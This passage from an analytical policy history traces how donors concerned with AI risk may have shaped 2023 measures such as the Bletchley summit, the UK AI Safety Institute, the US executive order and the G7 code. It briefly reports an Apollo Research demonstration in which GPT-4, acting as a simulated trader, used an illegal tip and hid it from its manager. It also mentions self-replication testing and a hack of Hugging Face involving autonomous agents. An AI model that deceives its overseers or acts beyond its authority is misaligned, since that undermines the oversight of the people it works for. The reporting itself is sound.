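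The account of how France and Germany changed their position is convincing, though both governments already wanted a national AI champion and might have resisted strict rules without much lobbying. The contrast between successful start-ups and unsuccessful American companies seems exaggerated, because Microsoft wanted a compute threshold and an upper tier, and the Act has both. Wang also describes the result as close to what the industry wanted, but the upper tier has binding duties that France, Germany and Italy had opposed only weeks earlier.

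Other academic work addresses different questions. Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, traces the same legislative process to see what strengthened or weakened the protection of fundamental rights. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) names President Emmanuel Macron, the big technology companies and LAION, a German nonprofit that supports open-source AI, among those who tried to influence the Act.

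Wang's three explanations all concern why the rules became weaker. A study of the donors would have to explain why three large governments failed to remove the binding rules altogether, and establish whether FLI or other funded groups helped Parliament resist them. It could start with the advice that Parliament's negotiators received between the joint paper of 19 November and the agreement of 8 December.

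## Records and accounts of the Bletchley summit and the UK AI Safety Institute

Neither the summit nor the institute needed an act of Parliament, so there are no successive drafts to compare as there are for the AI Act. The main evidence is dated announcements from 2023 and later recollections by officials and advisers. On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a policy paper that mentioned existential risk once. Ten weeks later it announced a world summit on AI safety.

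### Britain's position before the summit

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) left AI mostly to existing regulators, who would apply general principles in their own fields. The law firm RPC's *The "Unicorn Kingdom's" AI White Paper* describes the plan as "light on regulation" and says ministers did not intend to legislate.

*Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a blog post from autumn 2023, says the paper mentioned existential risk only once, when discussing how regulators should coordinate their risk assessments. A central unit would watch for unlikely but very damaging events, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence. A Cambridge researcher called this encouraging and offered to help in a response published by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn co-founded. The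 Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also saw "real promise" in the paper and particularly liked its suggestion that foundation models might need their own rules, according to CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (the government's technology department).

The British government had already voiced this worry in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In its National AI Strategy, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended. That phrase comes from the research field that the donors were funding. In June 2021, Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther had written *Future Proof* (2021), a report on extreme risks, for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. On AI, *Future Proof* recommended that the government follow research progress more closely,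 hire technical experts and keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

The timing means that funded advocates could have put the worry into the strategy, but Downing Street also had its own enthusiasts. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day there in July 2019, according to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026). He later recruited scientists and technologists, one of whom warned members of Parliament in 2021 that AI models could carry somebody else's politics.

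| Date in 2023 | Event | Relevance to the donors' influence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter asking for a six-month pause | The institute relied heavily on Buterin's money |
| 29 March | White paper | Funded groups welcomed parts of it |
| Mid-April | Ian Hogarth warns in the Financial Times against a race to "God-like AI" | Hogarth was an investor in AI companies |
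| April | The government commits £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce | Public money |
| 19 to 21 May | G7 leaders call for "guardrails" on advanced AI | Other governments were moving too |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Donors had given money to OpenAI and invested in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk | Open Philanthropy was a large funder of the center |
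| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit | The announcement cites the extinction statement |
| 12 June | Sunak announces early access to the three companies' models | He cites warnings from AI's "pioneers" |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce | He agrees to sell holdings in companies that build foundation models |

### What persuaded Sunak

Of the public warnings in the table, the extinction statement most clearly influenced what Sunak said. It came from a nonprofit funded largely by philanthropic grants, and its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed it (Hayward, 2023, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*). Sunak told broadcasters that week that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak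 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentions the warning in its third paragraph. The sentence became one of the best-known lines in Sunak's case for his policy, and he quoted it in full in a speech six days before the summit (UK government, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

Sunak may already have been convinced by then. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting of 24 May, reports that he surprised the three company heads by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety did not publish its statement until six days later. Perhaps somebody had shown Downing Street the text in advance, or perhaps the two sources had merged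 separate conversations in memory. An early copy would mean that a funded group's text had reached the prime minister privately. The official record, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), confirms only that the participants discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

TIME also reports that Sunak invited the three men to the summit at this meeting. If so, the idea of a summit came before the published statement, which could have helped to justify the event but could not have inspired it. TIME's sources may have been speaking with hindsight here too.

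Company leaders had been warning the government in private for some time. Dunn's account centres on Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley and arrived in Downing Street in 2022. De Zoete told the head of the civil service that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had admitted at the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of his own voice, much as fake videos had impressed Biden. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, warned a Cabinet Office minister about how persuasive a superintelligence might be.

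Dunn was writing three years later, and most of the people interviewed asked for anonymity, so the dates may be unreliable. But the account matches what Sunak said at the time. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks. He spoke alongside Hassabis that day, whom The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* describes as a government adviser on AI. In October Sunak again said that many of the biggest developers were worried about their own technology. He was relying on the authority of AI developers, who did not need Open Philanthropy grants to gain access to Downing Street.

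The Future of Life Institute's open letter is harder to connect to Sunak's decisions. The government published its white paper a week after the letter, and at the end of May Hayward still described the government's approach as "light touch". Sunak did not adopt the letter's main demand, a pause. But the letter did put AI risk on front pages, which probably made it easier for a Conservative prime minister to talk about the subject.

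There is a stronger case that Hogarth's essay shaped policy, since he was running the Taskforce two months later. But the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* justifies his appointment by his business career and the annual AI report he co-writes, and doesn't mention the essay. If the essay did get him the job, it influenced the institute more than it influenced the summit, which Sunak had announced before the appointment.

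Sunak also had reasons unrelated to extinction. In the London Tech Week speech he called growth one of his five priorities and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The summit announcement said that leaving the EU let Britain act faster. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that much of what happened in 2023 came from the prime minister's belief that time to act was limited. Sunak also thought Britain was small and nimble enough to do what other AI powers could not. Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks, so he is a better witness to the preparations than to the decision in June. Dunn suggests the less flattering motive that a country with no leading models of its own could do little except convene discussions.

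Sunak's quotation of the extinction statement is weak evidence that the statement persuaded him. If Altman and Hassabis had already persuaded him, he would almost certainly have quoted it anyway, because it was the most convenient proof that experts agreed. The statement more plausibly allowed him to speak more boldly. He would have risked ridicule by warning of human extinction on his own authority, but he could point to the hundreds of signatures that the Center for AI Safety had collected.

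### The agenda at Bletchley

The summit's first day had four discussions about risk, covering misuse, unpredictable advances in AI's abilities, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The first two are fairly common topics in security policy, and the fourth includes bias, jobs and disinformation. Loss of control is the topic most characteristic of the donors' concerns, although the government had accepted a version of that worry in 2021.

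The definition of "frontier AI" that the summit's organisers adopted is more likely to have come from AI companies than from *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that probably influenced the US order. It is closer to the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in late July. Both definitions combine a wide variety of tasks with a comparison to the most advanced existing models, whereas the paper defines frontier models by the danger they might pose to public safety. Sunak's announcement of 7 June had also referred to "frontier systems" a month before the paper came out. The two possible sources overlap, however, because people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had helped to write the paper.

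One roundtable on the summit programme asked what frontier developers should do to "scale responsibly". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, ties stricter safeguards to dangerous abilities as models grow. ARC Evals, a nonprofit team that tests models for such abilities, had helped with the policy and was promoting the idea to other companies. It was also one of the Taskforce's first partners. Because the phrase was new and fairly unusual, and its promoters were already working with the organisers, it is much better evidence of borrowing than "misuse" is. It could have come from Anthropic, ARC Evals or both.

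Funded groups also helped provide the summit's content. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report that its researchers and partners would give ten-minute demonstrations on the first day, about misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. One partner was Apollo Research, which had been founded that year with philanthropic support. It presented an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulated firm, used an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. Delegates who had never thought about deceptive AI saw an example of it.

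Clifford noticed that this vocabulary had spread to China. When he visited before the summit, the risks people there wanted to discuss were "extremely similar" to those in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the Beijing Academy of AI was talking about models that replicate themselves. Clifford said he did not know enough about the history to say how much of this was causal. If Chinese researchers were already using these terms, a British official could have picked them up almost anywhere, so their appearance on an agenda is little evidence of where they came from. The donors could still have funded much of the work that spread them.

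"Catastrophic", the most striking word in the final declaration, has a more definite origin. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) report in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept that description two weeks before the summit. They eventually accepted the word "catastrophic".

Other parts of the programme had nothing to do with the funded network. Before the summit, Sunak (2023) proposed in the Irish Times that countries should nominate a global panel to report on the science of AI, an idea he took from the UN's climate panel. According to the Institute for Government, a government discussion paper said that the overarching risk was a loss of trust that would deny people AI's benefits, a very different concern from extinction.

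The discussions did not always favour the donors' views either. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that the summit's readout described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and as posing no existential risk. On the first day, Kamala Harris, the US vice president, asked in a speech in London whether it was not existential for an old person to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley. Some thought powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety.

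Before the summit, people interpreted its agenda in opposite ways. The blog post with the count of the white paper's mentions of existential risk expresses regret that the summit's plans did not mention it at all. It also quotes Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought that British strategy was "primarily concerned with existential risks". The organisers had said that they were focusing on misuse and loss of control but did not wish to minimise wider harms. This could seem timid to readers worried about extinction and a capitulation to the effective altruists to those worried about discrimination.

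### How the Taskforce became an institute

The £100 million that ministers committed to the Taskforce in April 2023 was originally for more than safety. The record of the 24 May meeting links the Taskforce to better public services as well as AI safety, and on 7 June its job was still to "help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI". Five days later Sunak told London Tech Week that with this money Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security, according to a statement to Parliament.

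Safety work had taken over an existing budget, which gave a few people with clear ideas a good opportunity because they did not have to persuade the Treasury to find new money. They also had little competition inside the civil service. Dunn describes a scramble after ChatGPT in which at least seven government bodies wanted a part in AI policy and none had clear authority, while one department's staff lacked offices and email addresses. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

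When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his doctorate to join in April. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) says he "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. He was there before the summit was announced and before the Taskforce's purpose changed, so his recollections would probably be more useful than those of most of the people journalists have interviewed.

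Hogarth measured the Taskforce's growth in years of research experience, which rose from 3 in June to 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. The table shows where the people and partners named in the two progress reports came from.

| Origin | People | Partner organisations | Earlier money or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits | Paul Christiano (adviser), and researchers who had worked at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research | Donors concerned with catastrophic risk, directly or through a sponsor |
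| Research institute | None named | RAND, including Jeff Alstott's team | Open Philanthropy, as well as US government contracts |
| Universities | Yoshua Bengio (adviser), Yarin Gal, David Krueger, Rajkumar | None | Open Philanthropy had funded Krueger's research and Bengio's institute in Montreal, which also had money from Google |
| Government | Ollie Ilott (director), and as advisers Anne Keast-Butler, Matt Collins and Alex van Someren | None | Public money |
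| Companies and investors | Hogarth (chair), Clifford (adviser), Jade Leung | Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Trail of Bits | Leung came from OpenAI and had earlier worked at GovAI; DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company |
| Medicine and social research | Helen Stokes-Lampard (adviser), Rumman Chowdhury, Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined | Several kinds of funder |

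At least five of the 11 partners belonged to the funded network, and they were the ones closest to the Taskforce's central task. ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to replicate and adapt on their own, and the Taskforce planned to work closely with it on risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. Redwood and RAND were to help with the same programme. The commercial partners included Trail of Bits, which worked on cybersecurity, and Faculty, a British firm that was OpenAI's technical integration partner.

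The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November and kept its advisory board. About a year after Hogarth's arrival, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Leung was its chief technology officer by then, and Gal was one of three research directors. The others were Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who had both worked at Google DeepMind.

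### Earlier proposals for public testing

Two years before the institute opened, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Whittlestone was a Cambridge researcher who later moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. They reasoned that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation, so officials need a way to spot new abilities and harms early. The institute has a very similar stated mission, to prevent surprise from rapid and unexpected advances.

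The proposal and the institute differed more in their details. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor a wide field, including systems already in use and the general progress of research. The institute concentrated on a few companies' newest models and arranged to examine them before release. Ministers cited the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce as the precedent for the Taskforce, which took from it the freedom to make decisions quickly. They did not present the institute as a response to an academic paper. The vaccine precedent explains how the organisation worked, but not why it tested models for dangerous abilities.

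*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, is much closer to the institute's work. They wanted developers to test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as conduct cyberattacks or manipulate people, and whether it tends to do them. They also wanted outsiders to have access to the models, and recommended that governments track dangerous abilities, invest in external evaluation and eventually make audits compulsory. The British government did much of this but did not make the tests compulsory.

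The paper appeared on 24 May 2023, the day Sunak met the company heads, so its publication can't have led him to ask them for access. The ideas could have reached him more directly. Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, and more than half of the 21 authors worked there, at OpenAI or at Anthropic. The heads of all three companies were at the meeting. Other authors came from GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Christiano's Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. As with *Frontier AI Regulation*, this mix of authors makes it almost impossible to separate the donors' contribution from industry's.

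Four of this paper's authors, Leung, Bengio, Christiano and Siddarth, were working with or advising the Taskforce by the end of October, so the paper's link to the institute does not depend on similar wording. The government may have chosen them because it had already decided to test models, in which case their presence is a result of the policy. But they were still well placed to help choose the tests, having published a plan for this. Funded work therefore very probably influenced the institute's early research, whether or not it influenced the decision to create the institute.

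### Criticism of the Taskforce

In September 2023 Politico Europe argued against the Taskforce in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. According to a passage quoted in the blog post on the Taskforce, effective altruists wanted policy to focus on "the distant future rather than the here-and-now" but broadly believed that companies should pursue superintelligent AI at all costs. The second claim is doubtful, because the Future of Life Institute had just campaigned for a pause and several researchers in the funded network wanted to require developers to have a licence.

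The following month, The Citizens, a nonprofit that investigates technology and democracy, looked into Christiano, Clifford, Bengio and Krueger. It concluded that the Taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and that the influence of large technology companies and effective altruism explained the summit's focus on existential risk.

The ties it reported are mostly real. Christiano had worked for OpenAI and had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI money. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, was now advising Christiano's research centre, a partner of the Taskforce. The published version, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, adds that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The word "personally" is probably misleading, because research grants to an academic usually pay for a laboratory's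 staff and equipment. The money was still a great deal of support from donors with a strong interest in the subject.

The Citizens' investigation discussed only three of the seven advisers. The other four were the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, so if any one group dominated the board, it was the security establishment. The Citizens also asked why the government had not chosen researchers with a different outlook. By early September the government had announced partnerships with the Collective Intelligence Project, to develop social evaluations, and with Trail of Bits. Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, joined by the end of October, possibly too late for The Citizens to consider her.

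The government said that neutral outsiders had to test the models, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework", and that very few people knew how to do this. Hogarth described his recruits as some of the hardest people in the world to hire, because companies were paying them so much. This reasonably explains why the Taskforce worked with ARC Evals and Redwood. The donors' money mattered because they had spent years paying for research on dangerous AI when few others would, so when the government suddenly needed such researchers in 2023, it had to recruit many of them from organisations those donors supported. Without the grants, the Taskforce could have relied on former company employees, academics and security firms, but it would probably have had less to show at Bletchley after four months.

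The critics had a stronger case on conflicts of interest. The government announced that Hogarth would sell his holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to test them. For everyone else, it referred to the department's normal policy. The department did not respond when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Clifford was helping to organise a summit about the products of companies like Hassabis's while on leave from an investment company whose backers included Hassabis. This does not prove that Clifford favoured anyone, but the public had no way to check whether he did.

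Events after June also give some support to the charge that the companies had too much power over the Taskforce. The companies had promised "early or priority access" without saying what it involved. TIME reports that officials then asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed deeper tests, and that the companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they realised that they could do most of the planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked. They concluded that they had to stay on good terms with the companies because they had no legal power to demand anything. Officials also worried that company employees could watch the tests. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to put classified information into the models.

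Not every company liked the emphasis on safety. Dunn quotes a former official who remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the government was "putting people off AI". Meta gave its models away, and CSIS found that much of the scepticism about open models at Bletchley was aimed at its Llama 2. The companies Sunak listened to in May 2023 kept their models private and talked most about catastrophic risk. This lends some support to the suspicion that they stood to gain from his policy, although the policy imposed no rules on their competitors.

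### Sunak's job at Anthropic

In 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies whose heads he had met in May 2023. Former ministers had to ask an official committee, ACOBA, for advice before taking such jobs. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until two years after he left office.

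Sunak's job at Anthropic is weak evidence of his motives in 2023. A former prime minister with a Stanford business degree, many foreign contacts and a well-known interest in AI would be useful to the company. He would be about as likely to get the offer whether he had held the summit out of fear of AI, to improve Britain's standing or to please the industry. The long gap before the appointment weakens the evidence further, as does the fact that the government made its agreements with Anthropic under Labour, after Sunak left office in July 2024.

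ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward. He had not met the company one-to-one as prime minister, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to it. This is helpful but not conclusive, because ACOBA relied on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it and was not investigating the history of the summit. It also acknowledged that some of his policies could have benefited a company like Anthropic. His government's request for model weights is some evidence against a bargain, because Anthropic and its rivals regarded the weights as their most valuable property. Better evidence of a bargain would be a message from 2023 about a future job, or a decision that favoured Anthropic over its competitors.

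## Comparisons: what donors wanted and did not get, and what arose without them

Most searches for donor influence start from a policy and look back for funded work that resembles it. This method is biased towards finding influence, because a network that publishes hundreds of proposals will have one that matches almost any clause, and the search misses the proposals that governments ignored. One correction is to take a list of proposals that a donor's employee wrote before the policy and count both those that were adopted and those that were not. Another is to check whether similar rules appeared under governments the donors could not easily reach.

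### Scoring a funder's list against the US order

The closest thing to a donor's wish list is Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, which Open Philanthropy put on its website on 17 April 2023, six and a half months before Biden signed the order. Muehlhauser, who had announced the CSET grant in 2019 and sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares, wrote that these were his own tentative opinions and not Open Philanthropy's. He said that none of the ideas were original to him and that he was sharing them because many people had been asking. A match with the order therefore can't show that he influenced anyone, but the list is useful as a dated sample of what people in the funded network wanted that spring.

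Each idea is scored by the order's legal effect. An idea counts as adopted if the order imposes roughly the measure he described on the targets he had in mind. It counts as partly adopted if the order covers only some of those targets or imposes a weaker measure, such as a duty to report instead of a duty to act. Otherwise it counts as absent, even if the order requires study of the subject or consultation on it.

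| Muehlhauser's idea | Closest provision in the order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control exports of powerful models | Cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models | Absent |
| 2. Require security features on advanced chips | None | Absent |
| 3. Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Owners report large clusters | Partly adopted |
| 4. Track frontier models and license their development | Developers report the training of the largest models | Partly adopted |
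| 5. Require strict information security for frontier models | Developers report what protection they have | Partly adopted |
| 6. Require strict testing, some of it by an independent auditor | Developers report test results | Partly adopted |
| 7. Fund particular kinds of safety research | The Department of Energy builds tools and testbeds for evaluating models, if it has the money | Partly adopted |
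| 8. Fund research on defensive information security | Pilot projects use AI to find and fix flaws in government software | Partly adopted |
| 9. Let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law | None, and agencies are to take steps against unlawful collusion | Absent |
| 10. Require reports of some AI incidents | A safety programme collects clinical errors caused by AI in health care | Partly adopted |
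| 11. Clarify developers' liability for harm | None | Absent |
| 12. Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | None | Absent |

The order adopted seven of the 12 ideas in part and none in full. The other five are absent. Counting two of the seven as partial matches is generous. The health care programme works through voluntary patient safety organisations and has nothing to do with frontier models. The software pilots protect government systems, whereas Muehlhauser's main aim was to stop dangerous models from leaking. Stricter scoring would leave five partial matches and seven absences, though a more lenient approach might give the first idea partial credit for the reports on foreign customers.

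Ideas 3 to 6 should also not count as four separate successes, because all four became items in a single reporting rule. Once officials had decided to demand reports from the largest developers, it took little extra effort to ask about clusters, security and test results. From this list, the network got one important thing, in a much weaker form than Muehlhauser wanted, and some help for research.

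Muehlhauser also named policies he had left out on purpose, and the order contains some of them. Whoever helped with its clauses on powerful models evidently could not block the rest. He guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful, because it would speed up AI research overall and let more people train dangerously large models. The order directed the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of one within 90 days. He also weakly expected government funding for AI research to do more harm than good, and the order added at least four national AI research institutes to the existing 25.

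The score is somewhat unfair to the network. A president can't rewrite liability law or exempt companies from antitrust law by executive order, so those ideas had little chance of appearing in this one. The government did have the power to control exports of models, but it acted later. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the most powerful closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Trump's Commerce Department dropped it that May. An idea scored "absent" in October 2023 can therefore look like a brief success 15 months later. A reader of Lizka's *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* (2023), a copy of the list on the Effective Altruism Forum, set up prediction markets on the 12 ideas with a deadline of 2028.

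The total is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because seven partial matches out of 12 could be a good or a poor result for a list of ambitious proposals. An investigator could score a list of the same date from outside the network, such as the executive actions that Conner recommended that April for the Center for American Progress. If that list did equally well, the matches would more likely reflect a White House trying to cover everything than the influence of either group.

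### The failure of licensing

The network's largest defeat was on licensing. Muehlhauser asked for it twice, once for big computing clusters and once for frontier models. Alstott, Matheny and OpenAI's Sam Altman all raised it with Congress, and Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (May 2023) also proposed licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that included a licensing body.

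None of the four policies contains a licence. Even the EU Act lets companies put a model on the market without asking permission first.

The limits of presidential power can explain why the order has no licensing requirement, but not why Congress passed nothing, or why Britain and the EU, whose legislatures had the power to require licences, did not do so either. Opposition on the merits probably mattered more. The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Muehlhauser within three days in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, and noted that new iPhones need regulatory consent and that this had not held back progress much. But he wanted to know how strict the standard would be and who would decide. He flatly opposed the security features for chips, which struck him as "a complete surveillance society" for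 computers. Other critics thought that licences would favour OpenAI and Microsoft, which could afford to comply, over their smaller rivals.

The failure to get licensing counts against the strongest accounts of the donors' power. If funded experts could get what they wanted from governments in 2023, they should have got licensing, because the best-known AI company was on their side and senators from both parties were listening. The failure is much weaker evidence against claims that funded work changed the wording of particular clauses. The demand for licences may even have helped the reporting rule by making it look moderate, but only the officials who chose between them could say whether it did.

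### China's rules on generative AI

China was the only major power where companies had to get government clearance for AI services in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April, six days before Muehlhauser's list. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August. Any company offering the public a service that might sway opinion or mobilise people had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, companies waited for approval before releasing their chatbots to the general public.

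The government's reasons had little in common with the donors' concerns. The measures ban content that incites subversion and require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also cover discrimination, privacy, intellectual property and the labelling of AI-generated images and video. Officials were extending rules they had already written for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The measures set no compute threshold, list no dangerous capabilities, and don't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

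China regulated generative AI less than nine months after ChatGPT came out, without any help from these donors. This weakens any argument that Washington or London moved too fast in 2023 to have acted without such help. Donors aren't needed to explain the labelling of AI content either, since China and the United States both arrived at it, and Bruce Reed's fear of scams is enough to explain the American policy.

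The absence of catastrophic risk from the Chinese rules fits the view that this concern came from the funded network, but it is weak evidence. A one-party state that worries about what its citizens read would probably have written much the same rules even if the donors had spent heavily in Beijing. China was also exposed to the debate abroad. Clifford heard talk of self-replicating models there before Bletchley, and the government signed the declaration in November. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that does cover loss of control and help with weapons. This sequence suggests that the ideas spread from abroad, though Chinese scientists had been raising some of these risks themselves.

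### The G7 code of conduct

The G7's work looks at first like a second independent case. The leaders of seven rich democracies and the EU started the Hiroshima AI process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, they published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Its 11 voluntary points include internal and independent testing, protection of model weights, public reports on what models can do, and ways for users to identify AI-generated content.

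The G7 code's list of dangers shows its American origin. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, it includes the possibility that a model might make copies of itself. The White House had put the same unusual item in the voluntary commitments it negotiated with American companies in July 2023. The item is also in the US order, which required companies to report any tests they had done on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The White House was working to make the G7 code resemble American policy, and the order instructed the secretary of state to encourage allies to support commitments similar to those the American companies had made.

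The US order, the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code came out within four days, and the governments behind them were talking to each other throughout, so they are not three independent cases. Anthropologists have the same problem, which they call Galton's problem, because they can't always tell whether two societies with the same custom invented it separately.

Self-replication is useful to trace because the concern was specific to a small group. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for this ability before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and OpenAI described the tests publicly. Self-replication then appeared in the company commitments in July and in the US executive order and the G7 code in October. A government worried about fraud, jobs or propaganda would be unlikely to think of it, and China's measures of that summer don't include it. The funded network was very probably the source, although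 OpenAI, which asked for the tests and signed the commitments, may have brought the idea to the White House.

### The accord of September 2026

By 2026 the funded network was unwelcome in the executive branch, as the Pentagon's slogan against effective altruism suggests. Six AI companies still signed a safety agreement with Trump on 29 September, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The companies promised to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" and to give their oversight staff enough power (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Outsiders are to evaluate the models, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review the company's progress.

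Deadlines followed in December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force (also covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team that monitors safety, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

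The accord's authorship is better documented than that of any of the 2023 policies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, then took the idea to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg himself told reporters the company leaders had drafted the principles.

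Meta's chief lobbyist had complained in 2023 that Britain was putting people off AI by talking about safety, so the company had hardly adopted the donors' views. Its change of tone had more immediate causes. Duball attributes the latest push for safety to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack involved autonomous OpenAI agents and has led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. With company leaders also calling for slower development and Congress deadlocked, a voluntary agreement was the easiest response for everyone involved.

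Muehlhauser's 2023 list included outside auditors, but the US order did not require them. The accord shows that by 2026 the idea could advance without the network's help. It does not show that the idea would have existed without the network's earlier work, because five of the six signatories had already promised outside testing in the Biden administration's voluntary commitments. Zuckerberg could have been copying Meta's own earlier promise.

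The accord's reported commitments do not include telling the government about training runs. The accord has no compute threshold, since it applies to whoever signed, and the companies choose their own auditors. Industry, which wrote the text, kept the checks that companies run or pay for and left out the reporting rule at the centre of the 2023 order.

| Feature | China, August 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | US accord, September 2026 |
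|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Checks on models | Security assessment and registration | Internal and independent testing | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Self-replication on the list of dangers | Monitoring of "alignment" |
| Compute threshold | None | None | None |
| Likely origin | China's earlier internet rules | The American commitments of July 2023 | Meta, with the 2023 commitments as a precedent |

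### Industry as a rival cause

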